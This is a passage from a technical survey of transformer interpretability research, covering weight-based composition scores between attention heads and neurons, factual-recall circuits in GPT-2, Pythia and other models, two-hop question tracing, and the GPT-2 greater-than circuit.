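Xiao and colleagues designed the architecture for performance, and it matches ordinary transformers trained with more than three times as much compute. It adds 2.0 to 3.7 percent more computation and runs at 84 to 92 percent of normal speed at inference. A 2.8-billion-parameter version did as well on average as Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model across ten benchmarks. If developers adopt loom attention for this reason, whether findings carry over will matter less, because the models people want to understand will have these connections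 themselves.

Loom attention makes the connections between heads explicit, but they can still be complicated. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, nearly 1,000 heads share 64 slots by the last layers, so their outputs can overlap in memory. There is also more to trace, because the model uses more of its heads than Pythia does. In the second half of its layers, 74 percent of heads did more than attend to a default token, compared with 23 percent in Pythia. The MLP layers read only the ordinary residual stream, to which the heads still write through fixed weights, so tracing a head's output into an MLP layer still takes the methods developed for ordinary transformers.

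## Finding connections from the weights alone

A model's weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, so researchers can look for possible connections before running the model. In the formula for one feature's contribution to another through a head, the factor e_tᵀ W_O W_V d_s comes from the weights alone. If this factor is large, the connection is possible, but a prompt uses it only if the source feature is also active and the head attends to that feature's position. Attribution graphs and ACC++ find connections used on one prompt, while analyzing the weights finds possible connections, including those that matter only on prompts nobody has tried.

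### The composition score

Elhage and colleagues introduced a composition score to measure how well one head's output matches what a later head reads:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

The earlier component writes through the matrix W, and the later one reads through the matrix R. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the earlier component is a head, W is W_O W_V. If the later component is a head, R is W_Qᵀ W_K when it reads through its keys, the transpose of that matrix when it reads through its queries, and W_O W_V when it reads through its values.

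The same formula works for neurons, which write and read along single directions. Suppose one neuron writes along (3, 4) and a later neuron has input weights (1, 0). The product is 3 and the two norms are 5 and 1, so the score is 0.6, which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Doubling either neuron's weights doesn't change the score. Reversing the sign of one neuron's weights doesn't change it either, because the norm of the product is never negative. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the first neuron excites or suppresses the second.

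A head has many directions, and the score averages over them:

C² = Σ_k Σ_l p_k q_l cos²θ_kl

Here q_l is the fraction of the writer's squared strength along its direction l, p_k is the same fraction for the reader's direction k, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions. Suppose a head writes equally strongly along 64 directions and a neuron reads exactly one of them. Then C² is 1/64 and C is 0.125. So C can be low even when the neuron receives everything the head writes along the direction it reads.

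### Channels of one or two dimensions

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed composition scores for heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, where earlier experiments had already established which heads read from which. The scores were too noisy to use, and pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

They then split each head's OV matrix into 64 components using singular value decomposition, the same method ACC++ applies to QK matrices. Scoring the components separately made the connections much clearer. For the connection from S-inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) to name mover head 9.9, one of 8.6's components scored five standard deviations above the average. The other S-inhibition heads also had a single dominant component. A duplicate token head fed the S-inhibition heads mainly through two components.

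To test whether the model uses these channels, Merullo and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the inhibition score, which is the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the repeated one. Removing the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 percent, a sizeable effect for one of a head's 64 components. The effect was weak for one of the four heads.

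Another test showed why the full composition score had failed. Keeping only the best-matching component of each S-inhibition head reduced the inhibition score from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only each head's strongest component reduced it to 0.04. The full score gives the most weight to the strongest directions, so it mostly measured parts of the heads that had little to do with this task.

The channel transmits a name's position. Replacing an S-inhibition head's output with a multiple of the component's output direction made the name mover avoid either the first or the second name, depending on the multiple, regardless of which names were used. Patching the channel alone between matched prompts lowered the logit difference by 97.5 percent but changed the model's answer in only 35 percent of cases.

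Merullo and colleagues then tried longer lists. A prompt named several objects to buy, then all but one of them in a different order, and GPT-2 had to supply the missing one. They varied the outputs of three S-inhibition components together and recorded where the name mover attended. Different regions of this three-dimensional space made the name mover attend to different positions in the list. With about nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up, which may help explain why the model does worse on long lists.

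Choosing a suitable point in this space raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64 to 86 percent. On lists of eight, accuracy reached 51 percent, about what the unmodified model achieves on lists of four. The researchers chose the point using the right answer's position in the list, so the intervention would not help when the answer is unknown. The gain is still good evidence that the channel controls what the model retrieves.

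They found no such channel for key composition. For previous token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, no single component stood out. The heads may still be connected. An induction head has to recognise almost any preceding token, so the information it needs probably spans many directions, and a method that looks for one or two exceptional components would miss it.

The same approach can suggest new connections. Merullo and colleagues found that a component of head 8.3 matched name mover head 9.9 more strongly than any other head's component did. On test sentences, head 8.3 gave about 35 percent of its attention to a noun that suited the verb, as in "eat" and "pork", and about 5 percent to one that did not. Adding a multiple of the component's direction to the residual stream raised head 9.9's attention to the same words from 9 to 12 percent on average, but the effect was inconsistent across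 examples. The weights suggested a plausible connection, but experiments on text were still needed to determine its function.

### How high a score chance would give

A score of 0.04 is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated components would score. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) calls the score a coupling coefficient, C, applies it to every pair of heads, neurons and embedding matrices, and derives an exact baseline. (This Wang is not the first author of the IOI study.) Randomly rotating one component's directions gives an average C² of 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream, regardless of how the component's strength is spread over its directions. For GPT-2 small, d is 768, so chance corresponds to a C of about 0.036.

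The average score expected by chance is the same for all pairs, but the spread around it varies. Two heads that each use 64 directions equally have a narrow spread, because their many small overlaps average out. Two neurons have a wide spread, because they have only one overlap. By Wang's formula for the variance, a score of 0.04 is 11 standard deviations above chance for those two heads but only 0.2 above it for two neurons. Real heads use their directions unequally, so their spread falls in between.

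Wang computed the scores for seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 70 and 89 percent of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations from chance, averaged over queries, keys and values. In randomly initialised models, only 2 to 3 percent of pairs were that far from chance in either direction. In GPT-2 small, 55 percent of pairs scored above chance for keys and 34 percent scored below it. For values, more pairs scored below chance than above. When a pair scores below chance, the earlier head writes along directions that the later head reads less than it would read random ones. In training checkpoints of Pythia-160m, the high scores appeared within the first 1,000 steps and most of the low ones appeared only later.

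These results help explain why the raw scores looked like noise. Merullo and colleagues had compared known connections with random pairs of heads from the same trained model. If more than half of those random pairs also score above chance, a real connection may not stand out. The baseline shows that the scores overall are far from random, but too many pairs exceed it for it to identify a particular circuit.

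Wang therefore used a second standard, comparing each pair of heads only with pairs of the same kind separated by the same number of layers, and keeping those far above the median. This selected 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between GPT-2 small's heads. Previous token head 4.11 was the top-ranked source for the keys of all five known induction heads, including the one for which Merullo and colleagues had found no exceptional component. Together, the two results suggest that 4.11's connection to that head is strong but spread over many directions.

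Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, solve the problem differently, by ignoring how strongly a head uses each direction. Their projection kernel measures how many dimensions two heads share. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, it is about 5.3 for two random 64-dimensional spaces and 64 for identical ones. They ranked pairs of heads by this measure and tested how well the top pairs identified heads with known roles. The projection kernel scored 0.395 out of a possible 1, and the composition score scored 0.265. A random ranking would score roughly 0.25, since a quarter of the heads had known roles.

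The drawback is that a direction in which a head writes very little then counts as much as its strongest one. Even so, Yamagiwa and colleagues also found high scores between previous token heads and induction heads, but their measure missed some known connections, including those from the duplicate token heads to the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

Rotary embeddings, which most recent models use, are also a problem for these scores. Merullo and colleagues consider their query and key scores unusable in such models. Wang's formula leaves out the rotation, so strictly speaking, the query and key scores for Pythia only describe attention from a position to itself.

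### A group of thirty heads

Wang grouped GPT-2 small's heads so that connections were dense within groups and sparse between them. One group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads and two of the three name movers. To test whether the group mattered for copying, Wang gave the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model's loss normally drops by 12.4 nats on the second block because it can copy from the first. The table shows the share of this drop that disappeared under mean ablation.

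| Heads ablated | Number | Gain lost | Median for random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Previous token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The other 24 heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Whole group except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Ablating head 4.11 alone caused a loss of 1.9 percent and ablating the other 24 heads caused a loss of 13.5 percent, but ablating all 25 together caused a loss of 72.9 percent. The heads must be able to compensate for one another, which single-head ablations would not reveal. The random heads came from the same layers in the same numbers, so the group's depth and size don't explain the result. Loss on ordinary text rose by 0.51 nats, so the heads have other functions too.

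Wang chose this group because it contained the known induction heads, and did not test what the other groups do. Wang also did not compare the grouping with one based on raw scores, so it is unclear how much the calibration contributed. Pooling many connections may have helped too, since errors in individual scores matter less for a group of 30 heads than for one pair.

The result held up well in GPT-2 medium, where ablating the five induction heads reduced the gain by 4.7 percent, while ablating a group of 47 reduced it by 93.4 percent. Comparisons in larger models were less useful. The group in Pythia-2.8B contained 443 of 1,024 heads, leaving too few others in the same layers for a separate random set. Ablating random heads from outside the group, without matching by layer, reduced the gain by 2.9 percent.

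Wang also combined the weights of all heads to find directions that many of them share, and selected the two most related to position. Deleting these two directions from the stream removed 82 to 96 percent of the copying gain in six models. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats, so the deletion damaged much besides copying.

### From heads to neurons

For a head and a later neuron with input weights w_in, the coupling coefficient is

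C = ‖w_inᵀ W_O W_V‖ / (‖w_in‖ ‖W_O W_V‖)

In Wang's map of GPT-2 small, most neuron blocks are close to chance. One exception is the first layer, where heads tend to connect to neurons in the same layer more weakly than expected by chance. But each block shows the share of high scores minus the share of low ones, so a block can look neutral because the two cancel.

Pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small provide evidence for a small group of exceptionally strong connections. Of the model's 623 million pairs, about 14 would be expected to score at least 0.2 by chance, but Wang found 140,927, which is still only about one pair in 4,400. At a threshold of 0.5, where none would be expected by chance, there were 2,066. On ordinary text, the activations of these most strongly connected pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The correlation suggests that the model uses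 the connections, although two neurons can also fire together because they share an input.

Wang gives no such counts for connections from heads to neurons, and no experiment in the paper tests these connections. The closest experiment tests connections from neurons to heads. Ablating the 1,000 neurons with the strongest connections into the induction heads removed 19.5 percent of GPT-2 small's copying gain, compared with 0.1 percent for random neurons. Ablating only the top 100 removed less than 1 percent. The highly ranked neurons therefore mattered for copying, but their influence was spread over hundreds of them.

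If heads and neurons follow the same pattern, the weights could be used to shortlist the neurons that a head is especially suited to drive, but not to rule out the rest. A head that writes a vector of length 10 will typically add about 0.36 to the input of a neuron with weights of length 1, even if the two directions are unrelated. That may be enough to make the neuron fire if it is already near its threshold.

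*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) examines what drives neurons in a newly trained model with GPT-2 small's architecture. About a dozen earlier components supplied 90 percent of a neuron's net input. When Oskin counted contributions by absolute size, so that positive and negative ones could not cancel, it took many thousands of components to reach 90 percent. A researcher looking only at the weights cannot tell which of the many small contributions will cancel on a given prompt.

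Oskin also tried to predict from the weights which tokens drive a neuron most. The predictions recovered 58.9 percent of the top eight tokens, 37 times the chance rate, but fell below chance further down the list. The method requires comparing vectors in the form they take at the neuron's layer. When Oskin scored the earlier component against the output vocabulary and the neuron against its own layer, their scores had a correlation of −0.02. Scoring both against the neuron's layer raised it to 0.28. Finding the right form for a layer requires running the model on sample texts and averaging the layer's inputs, so the method does not use the weights alone.

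For a single prompt, researchers have little reason to rely on the weights alone, because one run gives every head's exact share of a neuron's input. But the weights aren't tied to particular prompts, so they could show, for example, that a head is well placed to activate a neuron that stays inactive on every prompt a researcher has chosen.

### Large weights that the model never needs

Wang says the map shows "potential connectivity, not traffic". *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), an Anthropic study, shows how far the two can differ. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, and multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million explicit weights.

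The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affected the prediction, it made it worse. Weights like this can arise because all the connections pass through a stream of only 256 dimensions, where they overlap. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so keeping the largest would not have separated them. Ranking weights by their effect on the model's predictions over about 537 million tokens worked better. Removing the lowest-ranked 70 percent raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

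In one example, an MLP transcoder feature fired mainly on line breaks, but its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text. Attention also carried position information to the feature, and the two inputs added up to a nearly constant amount. Someone who read only one of the two sets of weights would have wrongly concluded that position decides when the feature fires.

A compromise is to combine the weights with statistics on which features are active together. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), in a preliminary note from May, applies this to two features that both appear to represent green. They have similar top examples and output tokens, and both are active when the model is asked for the colour of grass. But the first connects mainly to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and the second to features for naming colours. Suppressing the second changed the answer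 about grass from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the first had no effect. When the model was asked for green's hexadecimal code, suppressing the first changed the answer to the code for blue.

Anthropic then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar features and asked it to pick out the feature in each group that would change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the right feature's rank improved from 0.457 with top examples alone to 0.381 when Opus also saw the later features. Direct output tokens helped less, giving 0.446, and all the information together gave 0.355. The improvement is modest and based on ten groups, but it suggests that downstream connections contain information about a feature's effects that its top examples do not.

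## Case study of factual recall

Pythia-2.8B completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone determines the sport, because many other people share each name. The model has to combine the two names, retrieve facts about the person, select the sport from those facts, and move it to the last position. Tracing this process requires following information from attention heads into MLP layers and then back into attention heads.

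### Assembling a name and looking it up

In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts on how Pythia-2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. The team kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50 percent, and began each prompt with a worked example about golf. The traced circuit has three steps:

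1. **Attention feeds the MLP layers.** At the last token of the name, heads in layers 0 and 1 copy in the earlier tokens. For a two-token name, the result is roughly the sum of one vector for the first name and another for the surname.
2. **MLP layers feed later MLP layers.** Layers 2 to 6 turn this sum into a vector from which a linear classifier can read the sport.
3. **The MLP layers feed attention.** Heads at the last position, above all head 16.20, attend to the end of the name and copy the sport to the output.

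To test the last step, the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a classifier built from the OV weights of head 16.20 and the output vectors for the three sports. It classified 98 percent of the athletes correctly, and about 90 percent when applied after layer 6. The team then removed all text before the name and mean-ablated every attention layer from layer 2 on. Accuracy after layer 6 was still 85 percent, compared with a third for random guessing. The model therefore looks up the sport whenever it reads the name, even if the prompt hasn't mentioned sports, and attention after the first two layers contributes little to this lookup.

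Head 16.20 contributes in two ways. At the last position, it reads the sport from the end of the name. At the end of the name, it attends to its own position and writes the sport again. Several later heads then move this second copy to the last position.

### What the lookup study could not decompose

The team spent much of its effort on the second step, trying to explain how five MLP layers with about 10,000 neurons each perform the lookup. Google DeepMind's account describes this attempt as mostly a failure.

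The simplest hypothesis was that single neurons recognise combinations of names. A neuron that computes ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1), where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, fires only when both are present. It could then write everything the model knows about the person. Three experiments contradicted this:

- The five layers should work side by side, without using one another's output. But mean-ablating the connections between them damaged performance, especially the connections from layer 2.
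- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts, except for two facts whose answers were both years.
- The neurons that feed head 16.20 should combine the names themselves. In fact, most of the combining had happened before the information reached them.

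For the third experiment, the team compared a neuron's average activation on names with both parts, only one part, or neither:

excess = E(both) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither)

A neuron that adds the two names has an excess of 0, while one that fires only on the combination has a positive excess. For the median neuron, only 23 percent of the excess arose at its own nonlinearity. The rest was already in its input and must have come from earlier MLP layers.

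The second hypothesis was that the early layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code, which later layers look up. Scrambling would solve a problem with simply adding the name vectors. A neuron that reads the sum and fires for both "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" must also fire for at least one of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". But pure scrambling would hide the sport until the lookup began, and a trained classifier could already partly read the sport in the early layers, with accuracy that rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. A mix of some scrambling and some gradual lookup is still possible, but the team found it very hard to test.

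One neuron in layer 5 was easier to interpret. Its activation is higher for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89 percent of the time, and mean-ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. However, it also fires on the word "External" in "External Links".

The team suspects there may be little to find in the early MLP layers. Knowing Jordan's sport doesn't help a model predict Duncan's, so there is no general rule to learn, and training may produce any weights that happen to give the right answers. They recommend treating these layers as a lookup table and studying how later components use the results. This is practical, but it leaves a gap in the trace between the heads that supply the name and the heads that read the sport.

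### Causal tracing

*Fact Finding* examined one kind of fact closely. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, had earlier looked for the place where recall happens across many kinds. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a comparison prompt:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save its internal values.
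2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one value from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested 1,000 facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL by adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, then restoring individual activations to their original values. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more.

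In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the stream at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring it in the lowest layers now had no effect, but in higher layers it still did. This suggests that the middle MLP layers turn information about the subject's name into information about the subject.

Not all models show this pattern. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers at the subject's last token. The paper blocks each module's output directly because it argues that freezing outputs at their noisy values doesn't suppress the influence of attention enough. But this result doesn't necessarily mean that Qwen stores facts in attention heads. In Pythia, blocking the early heads would also stop the name from being assembled,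 leaving the MLP layers with nothing to look up.

### Editing facts as a test of location

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by trying to rewrite facts in a middle MLP layer. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the layer's output matrix W as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle". The new value v is a vector chosen to make the model answer "Paris". ROME changes the matrix to

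Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C summarises the keys the layer receives on ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v. The edit affects other subjects to the extent that their keys resemble k. If C is the identity matrix and k is (1, 0), a subject with key (0, 1) keeps its old value, while one with key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60 percent of the change.

On a test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the inserted answer 99.8 percent of the time, up from 22.2 percent before editing. But ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 percent, so this score alone is weak evidence of where the model had stored the facts.

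In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that the location identified by causal tracing does not predict where editing works, and that editing weights in a different location can also change a fact. They also point out that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited location was necessary or the best choice, or that edits work better where the traced effect is larger.

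The editing itself may cause part of the mismatch. Suppose the original layers add 4 to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit to another layer adds 6 to the logit of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although the original fact is still in place. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, which would explain successful edits throughout those layers but not outside them. Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, from the research group of one of ROME's creators, summarises the critique as saying that retrieval involves many parameters and layers. Neither method can replace the other, because causal tracing estimates what a layer contributed to an answer, while editing shows what the layer can be made to contribute.

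### How the answer reaches the last position

Causal tracing shows where restoring information helps, but not when that information moves between positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) studies this movement with attention knockout. The method blocks the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions by setting those attention scores to minus infinity in every head of several adjacent layers, which makes the attention weights zero after the softmax. The paper then measures how much the probability of the answer falls.

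Geva and colleagues used about 1,200 correctly answered facts for each of two models, the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent. In a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", the last position thus receives information about the relation, "is owned by", before information about the subject. Knockout blocks only direct transfers in the chosen layers, and the information may already have moved in earlier ones, so they blocked several layers at once.

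They then examined what information attention can copy from the subject to the last position. At each layer, they converted the vector at the subject's last token into scores for the whole vocabulary and checked the top 50 tokens against words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Nearly half matched in the upper layers. Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced the share of matches by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent. The early MLP layers therefore supply many facts about the subject, most of them irrelevant to the question.

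Attention usually selects the relevant attribute of the subject. For 68.2 percent of the facts in GPT-2 XL, the answer was the top token in the output of some attention layer at the last position. In those cases, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject, so the heads did more than copy the most prominent word there. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the share of facts extracted this way from 68.2 to 30.2 percent, and blocking attention to the rest of the prompt reduced it to 31.5 percent. MLP layers at the last position produced the answer as their top token for 31.3 percent of the facts.

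The heads may also contribute knowledge of their own. In 30.2 percent of the cases where attention produced the answer (39.3 percent in GPT-J), some head's OV weights alone mapped one of the subject's tokens to that answer. All these results rely on reading intermediate vectors as if they were final ones, which is only an approximation, especially in early layers. Still, they are evidence against the view that MLP layers store all the facts and attention only moves them.

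### Several partial answers that add up

In this account, the last position uses the relation to query the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, describe a less orderly process, in which several independent mechanisms each add something to the right answer's logit. On "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads raise the logits of words associated with the Colosseum, and others raise the logits of countries in general. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers contribute as well. The following numbers are invented, but they show how this can work:

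| Token | Added because of "Colosseum" | Added because of "country" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two sources single out "Italy" only when added together. This account also explains why some heads retrieve an athlete's sport even when the prompt calls for a different fact. These heads add the same associations regardless of the question, and other components make the relevant one the model's top prediction.

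Patching between prompts about two landmarks would miss the general boost to country logits, which is the same in both prompts. *Fact Finding* compared each athlete with one who played another sport, so its circuit similarly omits components that raise the logits of all sports equally.

### Facts in the subject's vector

If the vector at the subject already contains the subject's attributes, the remaining components only need to select the relevant one. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) studies the limits of this idea using a construction in which each subject's embedding has one block for each relation. A person's embedding might contain blocks for "London", "physicist" and "English". If the question is about the person's occupation, the MLP passes on the "physicist" block and suppresses the others.

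For N subjects and R relations, an embedding dimension proportional to R log N is enough. The MLP can be equally small, because it stores no facts about individual subjects. In one-layer transformers trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects with 16 relations (65,536 facts), learned embeddings needed 128 dimensions for perfect recall, while fixed random embeddings needed 512.

The best evidence that the MLP learned to select comes from a transfer test. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained model, generated new random facts, and computed embeddings that encoded them the same way. The frozen MLP then answered many questions about facts it had never seen. When a model was too small to store everything, 78 to 84 percent of its mistakes were the subject's answer for a different relation, such as a person's birthplace instead of their occupation.

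In the small models, attention combines the subject and the relation, and the MLP uses the result to select the answer. This reverses the last step that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, where attention heads usually selected the answer. Both are possible in theory, since Ravfogel and colleagues also proved that R attention heads can select the answer without an MLP.

In real models, a name often spans several tokens, so early layers would have to build the subject's vector, as they do in Pythia. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such vectors in five pretrained models by training linear probes to predict answers from the subject's last token. When the subjects were people, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's rank rose from 0.44 at the embedding to 0.69 at the best layer. The best layers were usually between half and four fifths of the way through the model. These results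 fit both accounts, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

### Questions that take two steps

The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires a model to get from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas to Austin. Texas is called the bridge entity, since the answer depends on it but the prompt never mentions it. A single run of the model passes through each layer only once, in order. If the first step produces "Texas" at layer 20, but its capital is stored in the MLPs of layers 5 to 10, those layers have already run and cannot use the result.

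*Hopping Too Late* (Biran et al., 2024) found evidence that models can fail two-step questions because they start the second step too late. On prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", models tended to resolve the bridge entity, John Lennon, in early layers and to begin the second step only later. The researchers tested whether this was too late with back-patching, in which they inserted a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and ran the model onwards from there. This gave the information a second pass through the layers in between. Many questions that a model had answered wrongly were answered correctly with some choice of layers, which shows that the model had the necessary knowledge but could not apply it in time. Back-patching doesn't provide a way to fix the model, because the researchers had to try many pairs of layers and know the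 right answer to recognise which ones worked.

Ravfogel and colleagues' theory gives another reason why such questions are hard. If the model doesn't write out intermediate answers, their constructions for a question with k steps need either an MLP whose width grows with N × R or embeddings whose dimension grows with Rᵏ log N. With R = 16 relations, going from one step to two multiplies the embedding dimension by roughly 16. A lower bound shows that a size requirement of this kind is largely unavoidable.

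Both problems shrink if the model writes out "Texas" before answering. The word then becomes an input token and passes through every layer, including those that store its capital. In the theory, a one-layer transformer can answer questions of any length this way, with embeddings only slightly larger than those needed for single facts.

A correct answer doesn't prove that a model took both steps. Dallas and Austin often appear together in text, so a model could also learn a direct association between them. The Dallas question is therefore a good test of what different tracing methods can detect.

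### The Dallas question under three methods

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate features that promote the name of a capital. Both groups feed features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a weaker direct connection from Dallas to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it uses Texas as an intermediate step.

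Arora and colleagues found a similar structure in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their 23 hand-selected neurons form six groups: Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The Dallas neurons are in layers 0 and 5, the Texas neurons in layers 6 and 21, and the "say Austin" neurons in layers 30 and 31, which fits a two-step process. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

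However, the steering tests had mixed results. Changing the state neurons never altered the model's top answer, so either other neurons can compensate or the state neurons' descriptions are misleading. For each group of neurons, the researchers also showed the result for one chosen steering strength between −4 and 4, which biases the results towards success. A test of one "say a capital" neuron across 50 such questions is more convincing. Changing its activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions, so the model had apparently identified the state but no longer went on to name its capital.

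Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to trace the signals that control attention in Gemma-2 2B on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Earlier heads connect "state" with "containing" and "containing" with "Dallas", and head 16.3 connects "capital" with the final "is". MLP layer 17 then writes a signal at "is" that makes head 18.5 attend to tokens with geographic associations. This head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the last position, where MLP layers 18 and 21 and head 22.0 strengthen it.

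| | Attribution graph | Neuron circuit | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gemma-2 2B |
| Intermediate Texas step | Found | Found | None labelled |
| Head that moves the answer | Not identified | Not identified | Head 18.5 |
| Why heads attended to "Dallas" | Omitted | Omitted | Partly explained |
| What drives the MLP layers | Earlier features | Earlier neurons | Omitted |

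All three traces show information about Dallas leading to late components that promote "Austin". The traces differ in whether they include Texas, but ACC++ could easily have missed it because its traces stop at MLP layers. An MLP layer at "Dallas" could have retrieved Texas, and a later one could have added "Austin" at the same position, before head 18.5 copied it. Gemma might also have a direct association between the two cities. One could distinguish these possibilities by suppressing the representation of Texas at "Dallas" and checking whether head 18.5 still copies "Austin".

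The traces also come from three models, so some of the differences may be real differences in how the models answer.

### How recall circuits change during training

Even within one model, the components involved in recall can change during training. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) traced factual recall in 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B and in the finished model, working backwards from the output and keeping only contributions above a threshold. The number of contributing heads rose from 113 to 423, out of 1,024.

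From one snapshot to the next, heads used throughout a sentence kept their role 95 percent of the time. Heads that mattered only for the answers to particular facts kept theirs 48 percent of the time and became inactive 29 percent of the time. The set of these specialised heads in the last snapshot had an overlap of only 0.2 with the set in the finished model, where 1 would mean identical sets. But more than two thirds of the training took place between those two points, so the low figure doesn't show that the heads were still changing quickly at the end.

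The model's accuracy changed less over the same period. It first reached 80 percent at the fifth checkpoint for facts about locations, and at the fourteenth for facts whose answers are people's names. A head that retrieves a fact at one checkpoint may therefore serve a different function at a later one, even if the model still recalls the fact correctly.

MLP layers appeared more stable, which would fit the idea that they store the facts while the heads that read them change. The evidence for this is weak, as Hakimi and colleagues acknowledge. They treated each MLP layer as a single unit and used a much higher threshold for MLP layers than for heads. A layer with thousands of neurons could keep the same role throughout training even if the neurons that hold a particular fact changed completely.

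## Case study of comparing and adding numbers

*Fact Finding* suggests that there may be no general rule to discover in the layers that look up an athlete's sport. Arithmetic does follow rules, so researchers know in advance what a correct computation must produce. It is also the clearest case of attention layers supplying the inputs that later MLP layers use to compute a result, although some attention heads do part of the calculation themselves.

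### The greater-than circuit

A model that continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should assign higher probability to two-digit endings above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced how GPT-2 small does this in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* They built sentences from 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as wars and pilgrimages, and start years from the 1100s to the 1700s. They left out years that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as 1700, because "17" followed by "00" never appears in the model's input for ordinary text.

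The score is the total probability of the valid endings minus the total probability of the invalid ones. GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 percent, and its top prediction was always valid.

In the comparison prompts, the start year ends in 01. Nearly every ending comes after 01, so a component that receives this prompt raises years that are too early, and the score falls. Hanna and colleagues then used path patching to work backwards from the output, one component at a time:

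| Route tested | Components that mattered most |
|---|---|
| Straight to the logits | MLP layers 8 to 11, head 9.1 |
| Through MLP layer 11 | MLP layers 8, 9 and 10 |
| Through MLP layer 10 | MLP layers 8 and 9 |
| Through MLP layer 9 | MLP layer 8, head 9.1 |
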